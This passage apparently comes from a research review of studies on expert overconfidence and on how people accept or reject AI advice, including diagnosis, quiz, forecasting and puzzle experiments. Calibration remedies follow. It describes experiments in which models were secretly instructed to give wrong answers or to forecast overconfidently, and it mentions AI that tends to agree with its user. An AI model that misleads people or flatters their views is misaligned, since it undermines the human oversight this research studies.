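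When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning did not change this. Yu and colleagues conclude that biased output can mislead clinicians. But their measure is weak evidence that physicians accepted wrong suggestions, because it counts unchanged answers together with worse ones. A doctor who was wrong at first and then saw ten wrong suggestions had little chance of improving, whether or not they believed any of them.

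Specialists can benefit from an AI that is more accurate than they are. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 written cases, each about a different rare disease, then diagnosed them again the same day with suggestions from an LLM that was right in 36. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Copying every suggestion would have scored 90%, so both groups lost accuracy by trusting themselves too often. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the cases a second time.

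Physicians working at the edge of their competence may therefore have good reason to accept more advice, even if they also accept more wrong answers. A senior physician who accepted all 40 suggestions would have accepted four wrong ones and still made far fewer mistakes than one working alone. The danger the conjecture describes arises when physicians accept wrong answers because they overestimate how well they checked them, and these experiments did not record enough to measure that.

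| Study | Physicians and cases | Confidence | Explanation compared with a bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists with different amounts of mammography experience | Lowest among the inexperienced | No |
| Spitzer and colleagues | General and specialised radiologists, mixed cases | Not reported | Yes, with similar agreement when wrong |
| Yu and colleagues | Blood specialists and other doctors, rare blood diseases | Not reported | Only as a later step, with no clear effect |
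| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology physicians, dermatology questions | Not reported | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | Physicians with AI training, general cases | Not reported | No |

Spitzer and colleagues' data could provide a first test of whether the same specialists accept more of GPT-4's errors on cases outside their subspecialty. A neuroradiologist in the study, for example, would have seen both brain scans and scans of other parts of the body. Spitzer and colleagues matched cases to the radiologists' subspecialties and found that step-by-step reasoning improved specialists' accuracy on matching cases by about 13 points over working alone, but they did not report how often specialists accepted errors on other cases. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, so the comparison would be imprecise. Measuring overconfidence would also require a new study that asked the radiologists,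 before each case, how likely they were to notice a wrong diagnosis.

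## How confidence in one's own answer affects the use of AI advice

If confidence in one's own answer protects against wrong advice, as the mammography study suggested, an overconfident expert should be hard to mislead but would also reject good advice.

### Ability and calibration

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) separately measured how good people were at a task and how well they knew their own ability. They showed 732 online participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's percentage estimate. The researchers told these participants that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. Participants did not learn the right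 answers during the task.

The photographs without AI estimates gave the researchers two measures of each participant. Ability was the share of photographs for which the participant's probability was on the correct side of 50%. Confidence was how sure the participant was of the likelier answer, so a 30% probability that someone was over 21 counted as 70% confidence that they were not. From these they calculated

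calibration = −|average confidence − ability|

A perfectly calibrated person scores zero. Someone who is right 65% of the time but 80% confident scores −15 points, and so does someone who is right 80% of the time but 65% confident. Comparing averages can hide errors that cancel out, as Plous's example showed, but Caplin and colleagues got similar results with another measure of calibration.

About 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. Accuracy was 65.5% without the AI and rose by 6.9 points with it. The gain varied with participants' ability and calibration. The table is calculated from the paper's estimates, with "high" and "low" meaning one standard deviation above and below the average.

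| Ability without AI | Gain if well calibrated | Gain if poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most. Knowing one's own ability helps a person decide when to defer. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions. Someone who is right on 65% but believes the figure is 85% will keep their own answer whenever the two disagree, and so will score 65% when copying the AI would have given them 75%. Someone who is right on 85% but believes the figure is 65% will defer at every disagreement and score 75%, ten points lower than they would have scored alone.

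The results fit this reasoning. More confident participants did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident participants did relatively worse on those where it was wrong. Even with the AI's help, 68% of participants were less accurate than they would have been by copying its answer every time.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the conjecture, that overconfident people accept wrong answers from the AI. Here, their errors were mostly rejections of correct answers. But the AI gave only a percentage, so participants had no argument to check and couldn't be overconfident about checking one.

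### Other evidence that confident people resist advice

Studies of other tasks show a similar resistance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a 249-person experiment by He and colleagues, in which people who overestimated their own competence relied on AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's answer, with an odds ratio of 0.58. That result came from only 27 participants.

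Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Overconfidence is a likely reason, but the two groups differ in many other ways, including their experience with poor forecasting tools.

Professionals can also use good advice without benefiting from it. Caplin and colleagues built on an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, who gave radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. The radiologists took the predictions into account but combined them incorrectly with what they already knew, and on average they did not become more accurate.

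### Quiz teams with AI partners

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which experienced players used AI. The 23 players, several of whom had appeared on national game shows, formed nine teams, and each team chose two of 16 AI agents as partners for a match. In one part of the game, the team agreed on a first answer, read each AI's answer, confidence score and short explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams made 1,440 such decisions. The first answers let the researchers tell when an AI's suggestion had changed a team's answer.

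| Answer | Right |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.6% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.2% |
| The better of its two AIs on each question | 77.5% |
| Team's final answer | 81.4% |

The teams did slightly better than someone who always knew which of the two AIs to trust. When their first answer was wrong and an AI had the right one, they failed to adopt it only 3.7% of the time. They gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one 1.5% of the time.

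The 1.5% covers only cases in which the team started with the right answer, so it leaves out the situation that matters most for the conjecture. In about half of all cases, the players had no first answer or were not confident in it. They then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was wrong in about a quarter of these cases, so these players accepted a wrong answer in roughly 13% of all decisions in the study.

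A team that accepted an AI's answer did not necessarily believe it. Teams earned ten points for a right answer and faced no penalty for a wrong one, so a team with no idea had good reason to repeat whatever an AI suggested. An expert who approves a wrong argument may do real harm, and so should be more willing than these teams to say "I don't know".

The teams were much worse at using good advice when one of the AIs made the same mistake they had. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team missed the right answer 60.7% of the time. The exact rate is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 57.6% and a chart in its appendix shows 72% of 25 cases, but the effect is large by any of these figures. In the same chart, when both AIs gave the right answer, teams whose first answer was wrong missed it in only 1% of 200 cases.

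Trusting the shared answer was usually sensible, although Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The chart shows 184 cases in which a team and one AI were right and the other AI was wrong, against the 25 in which only the other AI was right, so a team that always kept a shared answer would have been right in 88% of these cases. The players trusted agreement with one AI, even when it misled them, because it was normally good evidence. Agreement would be weaker evidence for an expert whose AI had learned the same mistake from the expert's field or tended to agree with its user.

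This result is the closest of the quiz-team results to a case where an AI argues for a view the expert already holds. Confidence in the first answer did not protect the teams here, because the AI's suggestion reinforced it.

Strong teams tended to miss good suggestions, weak teams tended to accept bad ones, and middling teams struck the best balance. The researchers attribute the strong teams' errors to overconfidence. However, the study had only nine teams, and a researcher judged the players' confidence from recordings of the games rather than from numerical ratings by the players.

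Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, but these features only weakly predicted whether the answer was right. GPT-4o's ratings of whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question were a better predictor. This suggests that even experienced players, when checking explanations, judged them partly by surface features.

### A forecasting assistant told to be overconfident

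Resisting an AI's advice can be a mistake even when the AI is badly calibrated. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park, Tetlock and colleagues (2024) asked 991 online participants to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights worldwide on the last day of 2023.

Every participant could consult an AI assistant. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to forecast like a superforecaster by starting from base rates (how often similar events had happened), weighing evidence on both sides and giving a range of uncertainty. Another group used the same model, prompted to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model that the researchers had told not to forecast.

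The table gives each group's average error, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Lower is better.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to forecast well | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to forecast badly | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The well-prompted and badly prompted versions of GPT-4 Turbo both improved accuracy, by between 24% and 28%, and the difference between them could have been chance. One question strongly influenced this result. It was about Bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of the computing power behind the currency, which some participants may have confused with its price in dollars. People with the badly prompted assistant gave far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the well-prompted assistant improved accuracy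 by 41% and the badly prompted one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, so these two figures are less reliable than the main result.

The bad prompt made the model's forecasts worse. When the researchers asked both versions directly, the badly prompted one was further from the truth on all six questions. Its forecast of how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the other version.

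The assistant could still help because a prompt to reason badly does not remove what the model learned in training. GPT-4 Turbo could roughly estimate the size of most of these quantities, which many participants presumably could not. Participants could also combine its forecast with their own. Suppose the true number of flights is 10,000 and a participant's first guess is 5,000. The badly prompted assistant, which was 46% too high on this question, would forecast 14,600. Both forecasts are poor, but their average is 9,800, which is close to the true number.

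The scoring also did not penalize participants if the assistant's overconfidence had made them too sure of their answers, because they gave only a single number for each question. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder about the questions. Their experiment cannot show how either assistant compares with no assistant, because the control group also had an assistant.

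Little of this benefit is likely to carry over to checking arguments. A forecaster can get closer to the truth by averaging a bad estimate with their own, but an expert who has to approve or reject a proof has no similar way to combine a false step with their doubts about it.

### Growing more confident after using AI

The studies so far treat confidence as something people have before they see the AI's advice, but using an AI can also raise it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved short puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

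Participants could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

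As with the physicians, following a wrong answer does not always mean the AI caused the mistake. People with AI consulted it and followed its answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was wrong. Across all such puzzles, their accuracy was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people without AI. So the AI probably caused the mistake in about a third of the cases where people followed its wrong answer. In the others, they would probably have given the tempting wrong answer anyway.

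People with access to the AI were also more confident, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those without it. Because the AI was wrong about half the time, people with access to it averaged only about 51% accuracy. They were overconfident by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and their ratings did not differ reliably between puzzles where the AI was right and those where it was wrong.

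People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test did so less often. When people were paid for right answers and given immediate feedback, they rejected wrong advice about twice as often, but they still followed most of it.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) examined people's confidence before and after they saw advice. Participants planned events such as a dinner party or a camping trip. In the first experiment, 200 people could request a plan written by GPT-4, and those less confident in their own planning requested one more often. In the second, with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who saw the AI's plan. Seeing it made people more confident in themselves as well as in the AI.

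The researchers removed one important step from every AI plan. People who relied on the plans wrote more detailed ones of their own, but they did not check the AI's text thoroughly and missed key information. Noticing the omission resembles one of the harder parts of reviewing an argument, because when a step is missing, nothing on the page looks wrong.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US law-school admission test with GPT-4o. Participants got about 13 right on average, about three more than people in an earlier study without AI, but believed they had got about 17. A second experiment with 452 people found the same pattern, even though the researchers paid participants for judging their scores accurately. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*,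 most users rarely sent the AI more than one message per question.

Participants with higher AI literacy, especially those with more technical knowledge, were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. They rated their own literacy in a questionnaire, so some may simply rate themselves highly on everything. The finding resembles Atir and colleagues' work on overclaiming, in which people who felt knowledgeable were more likely to claim to recognise terms that did not exist. Neither result shows that learning about AI makes people worse at judging themselves.

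### From laypeople to experts checking an argument

Most participants in these studies were laypeople doing tasks that needed no training. The forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues and the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues were professionals, and the quiz players were experienced, but none of them reviewed a long argument.

The evidence that confident people resist advice is about confidence in their own answer, so it should apply only to experts who already hold a view, as the superforecasters debating AI risk did. Experts without a view may behave more like the quiz players who had no first answer and nearly always adopted an AI's answer.

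The experiments in which AI raised people's confidence come closer to measuring confidence in their own checking, because someone who accepts an AI's solution and feels sure of it is relying partly on having noticed nothing wrong. But Shaw and Nave, Colombatto and colleagues, and Fernandes and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their answers or plans, or how many answers they had got right. None of them asked people how likely they thought they were to notice an error. Experts may also be better than laypeople at spotting faults in their own subject, as the very experienced radiologists were.

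Expertise may help less with noticing that advice has had an influence. In the essay *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026), a science writer describes an experiment in which estate agents and students saw property listings with altered prices. The altered prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment. Requarth adds that no study has yet followed scientists using AI in their own field to look for unnoticed changes in their thinking.

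A study of experts would have to measure their confidence in their answer and their confidence in their checking separately, before they read the argument, because the two effects could cancel out. Suppose experts are 5 points less likely to accept a wrong argument against their answer when they are 10 points more confident in that answer, and 5 points more likely to accept it when they are 10 points more confident in their checking. An expert who is 10 points too confident in both would accept as many wrong arguments as a well-calibrated colleague. A researcher who measured only general overconfidence would conclude that it made no difference, even though each kind has an effect.

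## Calibration training, feedback and scoring for experts

Confidence in one's answer and confidence in one's checking may need different remedies. Researchers have mostly worked on the first, and one of their clearest successes came in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US government research agency. Five teams competed to forecast world events, and one of them, the Good Judgment Project, did so much better that IARPA stopped funding the other four after the second year. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's members made over three tournament years of about nine months each.

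The 344 questions resolved unambiguously, usually within a year. One was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. IARPA left out questions it considered too easy. Forecasters gave a probability for every possible outcome and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. They received Brier scores as questions closed and were ranked on a leaderboard.

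The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without training. The training took an hour and came before the first forecast. It taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence and gave them a short test, in which they stated their confidence in each answer and then learned how accurate they had been.

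In the table, confidence is the probability that people gave to the outcome they thought most likely.

| Group | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training and teamwork together reduced overconfidence to about 1%. Training mostly made people less confident, while teamwork mostly made them more accurate. The effect of an hour's training showed no sign of fading over nine months.

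Forecasters were still often wrong when they felt certain. They assigned a probability of 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, and 16% of those were wrong, compared with 10% of forecasts made at 95%. Accuracy dipped near certainty in all four groups, so training did not eliminate the problem.

### Which parts of the tournament helped

Moore and colleagues suspect that clear questions and regular scores also reduced overconfidence. Even untrained forecasters who worked alone had both, and they were overconfident by only 4.3 points, compared with 9 points in the quiz studies that Juslin and colleagues reviewed. But every forecaster had them, so the experiment cannot show how much either contributed.

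Repeated practice seems a less likely cause. Forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. The scores may have helped the effects of training last, but no group received training without scores.

The forecasters also had an easier task than many experts do. Moore and colleagues report that in Tetlock's earlier study, experts were overconfident by more than 20 points on long-range questions in their own field, but by only about 3 points on short-range questions outside it. The tournament was closer to the second case. Its forecasters were well-informed citizens who had not been chosen for their knowledge of the topics, and its questions stayed open for 114 days on average. Short-range questions and the lack of a public reputation to defend may explain part of their good calibration.

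In the tournament, training helped on many subjects, from papal elections to nuclear tests. People who rated themselves more expert on a question were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated on it. This does not support the idea that calibration gets worse the further a question is from what people know best, although self-ratings are a crude measure of that distance.

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes an older training programme in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it did not carry over to questions with the same answer format but different content.

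People had probably learned a simple correction to their numbers. For example, someone who finds that their "90%" answers are right 75% of the time could start saying "75%" instead, which would make them well calibrated on that material. On harder material, where they are right only half the time when they feel equally confident, they would still be 25 points too confident, and they wouldn't find out without new feedback.

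### Feedback on easy and hard X-rays

In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) tested whether feedback works equally well on easy and hard cases. They randomly assigned Dutch medical interns to three groups and had them diagnose 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five options and rating their confidence from 0 to 10. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and the third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. In total, 116 interns completed the study.

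The researchers measured calibration with R², the share of the variation in accuracy that confidence accounts for, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Feedback during practice | Right on new X-rays | Average confidence | R², easy cases | R², hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

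Feedback made confidence a better guide to accuracy on easy X-rays, though still a weak one, and made no difference on hard X-rays. If hard X-rays resemble questions at the edge of an expert's competence, feedback may not help experts with those questions, where they would need it most.

The evidence for that failure is weak because the test contained only two hard X-rays. An intern's accuracy on two cases can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so luck would mostly hide any real link between confidence and accuracy. R² is also narrower than calibration, since it measures how closely confidence tracks accuracy across interns, not whether the two match. If every intern were 30 points too confident, R² could still be a perfect 1, because the more confident interns would also be the more accurate ones.

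Staal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kuhn and colleagues in which telling medical residents whether they were right did not improve their calibration on difficult cases.

The averages also suggest that feedback reduced overconfidence by making interns better at reading X-rays, not by making them less confident. Without feedback, interns were overconfident by about 8 points. With it, the gap disappeared because their accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points while their confidence rose by only 6 or 7. That is a good result for a training course, but it depends on a teacher who knows the right answers, which an expert reading an AI argument on an unfamiliar question doesn't have.

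### Looking again at a first diagnosis

Experts who get no feedback can still reconsider their judgments. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) tested reconsideration with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, including ringworm, leprosy and melanoma. They had 30 seconds to give a diagnosis and rate their confidence in it.

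One group then spent three and a half minutes reflecting on each case. They listed what they could see that supported their diagnosis and what counted against it, named two alternative diagnoses, and did the same for each. The other group spent the time searching a puzzle for medical terms. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating.

| Cases | Group | Right | Confidence | Gap |
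|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six easier | Puzzle | 60% | 66% | 6 points too high |
| Six easier | Reflection | 77% | 69% | 8 points too low |
| Six harder | Puzzle | 17% | 52% | 35 points too high |
| Six harder | Reflection | 23% | 59% | 37 points too high |

Across all 12 cases, students who reflected were more accurate (50% versus 38%), but the difference in calibration could have been due to chance. On the harder cases, the students who reflected were still overconfident by 37 points.

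The study has two weaknesses. The researchers alternately assigned whole classes to the two groups instead of randomizing individual students. They also sorted the cases into easier and harder using the same students' performance, which exaggerates the hard–easy effect. This second problem affects both groups alike, so it does not explain why reflection failed to narrow the gap.

Costa Filho and colleagues suggest that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, so the gap in knowledge that causes a mistake can also hide it. Suppose a student mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole. The irregular border is evidence against that diagnosis, but only a student who knows that harmless moles usually have regular borders will write it down. A student who doesn't know this can look at the border for three minutes and find nothing wrong.

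An expert checking an argument has the same difficulty. In the first section's example, a statistician who designs clinical trials reads an argument, based on hospital records, that a drug works. If doctors gave the drug mainly to healthier patients, comparing them with untreated patients is unfair. A statistician who has never learned to look for this problem could check the argument line by line and become more confident in it.

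People may be able to get around this problem because they can know how often they are wrong without knowing which answers are wrong. A student who had scored 20% on the last hundred photographs of this kind could sensibly start from 20% confidence in each new diagnosis, however convincing it felt. The Good Judgment Project's training similarly taught people to start from how often such events happen. But this requires a record of past results, which the dermatology students lacked. When they estimated at the end how many of the 12 they had got right, their estimates were not reliably related to their scores.

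### Considering the opposite

The reflection exercise is a longer version of a remedy that psychologists call "consider the opposite", in which people who have reached a conclusion write down why it might be wrong. This is more specific than telling them to "be careful" or "keep an open mind", because they have to look for evidence that people tend to overlook.

In their first experiment, Koriat and colleagues asked volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers answered ten questions normally. For ten more, they listed every reason they could find for and against both answers before choosing, and rated the strength of each reason. Their calibration was markedly better when they listed reasons, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they gave with 90% or 100% confidence.

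The second experiment showed which part of the exercise mattered. Its 200 participants chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons and then stated how confident they were.

| Reasons written down | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|
| One supporting the answer | None |
| One contradicting it | Significant improvement |
| One of each | Slight improvement, possibly chance |

Supporting reasons probably made no difference because people think of them anyway. When people had to give both kinds, the contradicting reason often only qualified the supporting one. Objections were also hard to produce. The researchers excluded 11 people in the second group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons, but the improvement was still significant with them included.

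This may help explain the dermatology result. Those students also listed evidence on both sides after choosing an answer, which was the version with the weakest effect. On the harder photographs, they may not have known enough to find a real objection.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) extended the idea to how people judge new evidence on social issues, which is closer to reviewing someone else's argument. It also applied the idea to how people test their first impressions of someone's personality. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) reports that the strategy reduced bias in how people processed the new information.

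Mussweiler and Strack also tested this on working professionals. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to garages and dealerships and asked 60 mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the trade, what it was worth. He first gave his own guess of either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. An independent expert had valued the car at between 3,300 marks (selling to a dealer) and 4,500 (buying from one). The suggested price could pull the professionals' estimates towards it, as the listing prices did with the estate agents, but it had less effect on those who first had to list arguments against it.

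The experiment resembles checking AI advice in that the professionals were reacting to someone else's figure. But they were working within their own trade, with the car in front of them, and could easily think of objections. The experiment did not test whether they knew how accurate they were, or whether the exercise works when objections are hard to find.

Warning people is not enough. Mussweiler and Strack cite experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which people were swayed just as much by a suggested number even when they knew that it might distort their estimate, and in which direction.

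Considering the opposite needs no feedback, so an expert can use it on any question. But when a question is at the edge of their competence, finding no objection is only weak evidence that an argument is sound, and treating it as strong evidence would make them more overconfident. None of these experiments measured that risk.

### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method that changes how much weight each expert gets, without trying to change the experts' habits. Experts answer the client's questions along with test questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. Lin and Bier studied expert ranges produced with this method.

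Each expert receives two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Informativeness is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off.

The table gives an invented, simplified example with ten test questions, 90% ranges and a cut-off of 5%.

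| Expert | Ranges that missed | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 26% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 57% |
| B | 5 of 10 | 0.2% | 2.0 | 0.003 | 0 |
| C | 1 of 10 | 65% | 0.3 | 0.20 | 43% |

Expert B sounds the most precise but gets no weight, because a calibrated expert would miss five or more questions out of ten only about once in 600 sets. If A puts the chance that a flood will overtop a barrier at 20%, B at 1% and C at 30%, weighting them equally gives 17%, while Cooke's weights give 24%.

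Many experts on real panels resemble expert B. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that only 133 of 516 experts in 49 studies scored above 5% for statistical accuracy, but most panels had at least one expert who did.

### Does the weighting work on new questions?

Performance weights will look good on the questions used to calculate them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether they also help on other questions, and whether the scoring gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly. Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach on 40 studies and found no significant difference between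 performance and equal weights.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, which makes the combined chance of tails 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert's forecast fits the remaining flips better and gets four times the weight of the second's. The combined chance of tails drops to 32%, and the analyst then tests that forecast on the tail they removed.

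Colson and Cooke instead calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and scored them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues, using more studies, found that they did better in 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good and the studies independent, performance weights would do at least this well about two times in ten million. Cooke is an author of both evaluations, so confirmation by researchers with no stake in the method would be valuable.

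Performance weighting beat equal weighting because it gave narrower ranges. On new questions, performance-weighted panels had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.54 of equally weighted panels. A client who only wanted to avoid overconfidence would therefore have done a little better with equal weighting. Performance weighting is useful when the client also needs a precise answer.

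Equal weighting protects against overconfidence only if the organisers average the experts' probabilities. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes and which hides their disagreement. Averaging the probabilities gives a range of about 0 to 11, which keeps both possibilities open. This problem arises in practice, since some experts at the Boston embankment gave ranges that did not overlap.

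Test questions can identify better experts only if the differences between experts are more than luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per panel. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. If experts differed only by luck, this would be expected in two or three studies. Some experts therefore seem to be consistently better calibrated than their colleagues, at least on questions of the same kind.

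Performance weights do not always beat equal weights. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, they did worse no matter how many test questions the analysts used to set the weights.

Experts need to be tested even when they agree. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels of at least ten experts each and found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed. He advises people who want better forecasts to look for better experts rather than larger groups.

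### Test questions for people who check arguments

Cooke's method selects well-calibrated experts but does not train anyone, so an overconfident expert who gets no weight stays overconfident unless someone shows them their results. The method also works without quick feedback on the questions that matter, because it judges experts on test questions. Its success therefore depends on how closely the test questions resemble the ones that matter. The quantities that clients ask about are rarely observed, so even the evaluations on "new" questions used test questions that the analysts had held back.

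The equivalent for reviewers of AI arguments would be a set of arguments containing errors whose locations the organisers know. Each reviewer would predict what share of the errors they would catch, then learn what share they actually caught. This would measure reviewers' confidence in their own checking, which none of the remedies in this section targeted directly.

The arguments would have to come from the area in question. A statistician's catch rate on trial designs might be a poor predictor of their catch rate on hospital records, and an average over both would hide the difference. The test would also need many arguments. If a reviewer catches four errors out of ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. With 40 out of 100, the range narrows to between 30% and 50%. Few organisations could prepare 100 realistic errors for every area in which their experts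 might meet an AI argument. Unfamiliar areas, where a measured catch rate would be most useful, are probably the hardest to prepare for.

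## Changing how people review AI answers

Researchers have also tested simpler measures on people judging an AI's answers. Counting only the wrong answers that people reject doesn't show whether a measure works, because someone who rejected every answer would get a perfect score.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. A reviewer who becomes warier of everything might reject ten of the answers roughly at random. On average, that avoids 2.5 wrong answers and loses 7.5 right ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This may be true of a bridge design, where rejecting a sound calculation wastes an engineer's time and accepting a bad one could kill people. But if the reviewer knew where to be wary, and eight of the ten rejected answers were wrong, they would lose only two right ones.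 A measure is much more useful if it shows reviewers where their checking is weak than if it makes them more cautious everywhere.

### Arguments for both answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew little about these subjects and were right 55% of the time on their own. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, before giving a final answer and a probability. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three of each person's four right.

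Half of the participants read two arguments the model had written, one for each answer, before they questioned it. This is a version of the "consider the opposite" technique that does not require people to think of the objections themselves. It could therefore suit reviewers near the limits of their expertise, who may not know enough to come up with objections.

Participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy implies that they were wrong on about 100 of the 576 it got right. Doubting the model therefore lost them more correct answers than it gained.

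Participants doubted the model more when it was wrong. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up 82% confident in the model's answer when it was right and 69% confident when it was wrong. In 40 of the 72 successes, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together the answer from several of them. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

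People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. By the same calculation, an undecided person would have ended up about 74% confident in it, compared with 83% without the arguments. This extra doubt was not clearly greater when the model was wrong, which suggests that people became more cautious in general. Even so, the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, with no clear loss on the others. This may be because people were already less confident in the model's wrong answers. A little more doubt would then have pushed their confidence in some of those answers below 50%, while their confidence in right answers fell but stayed above 50%.

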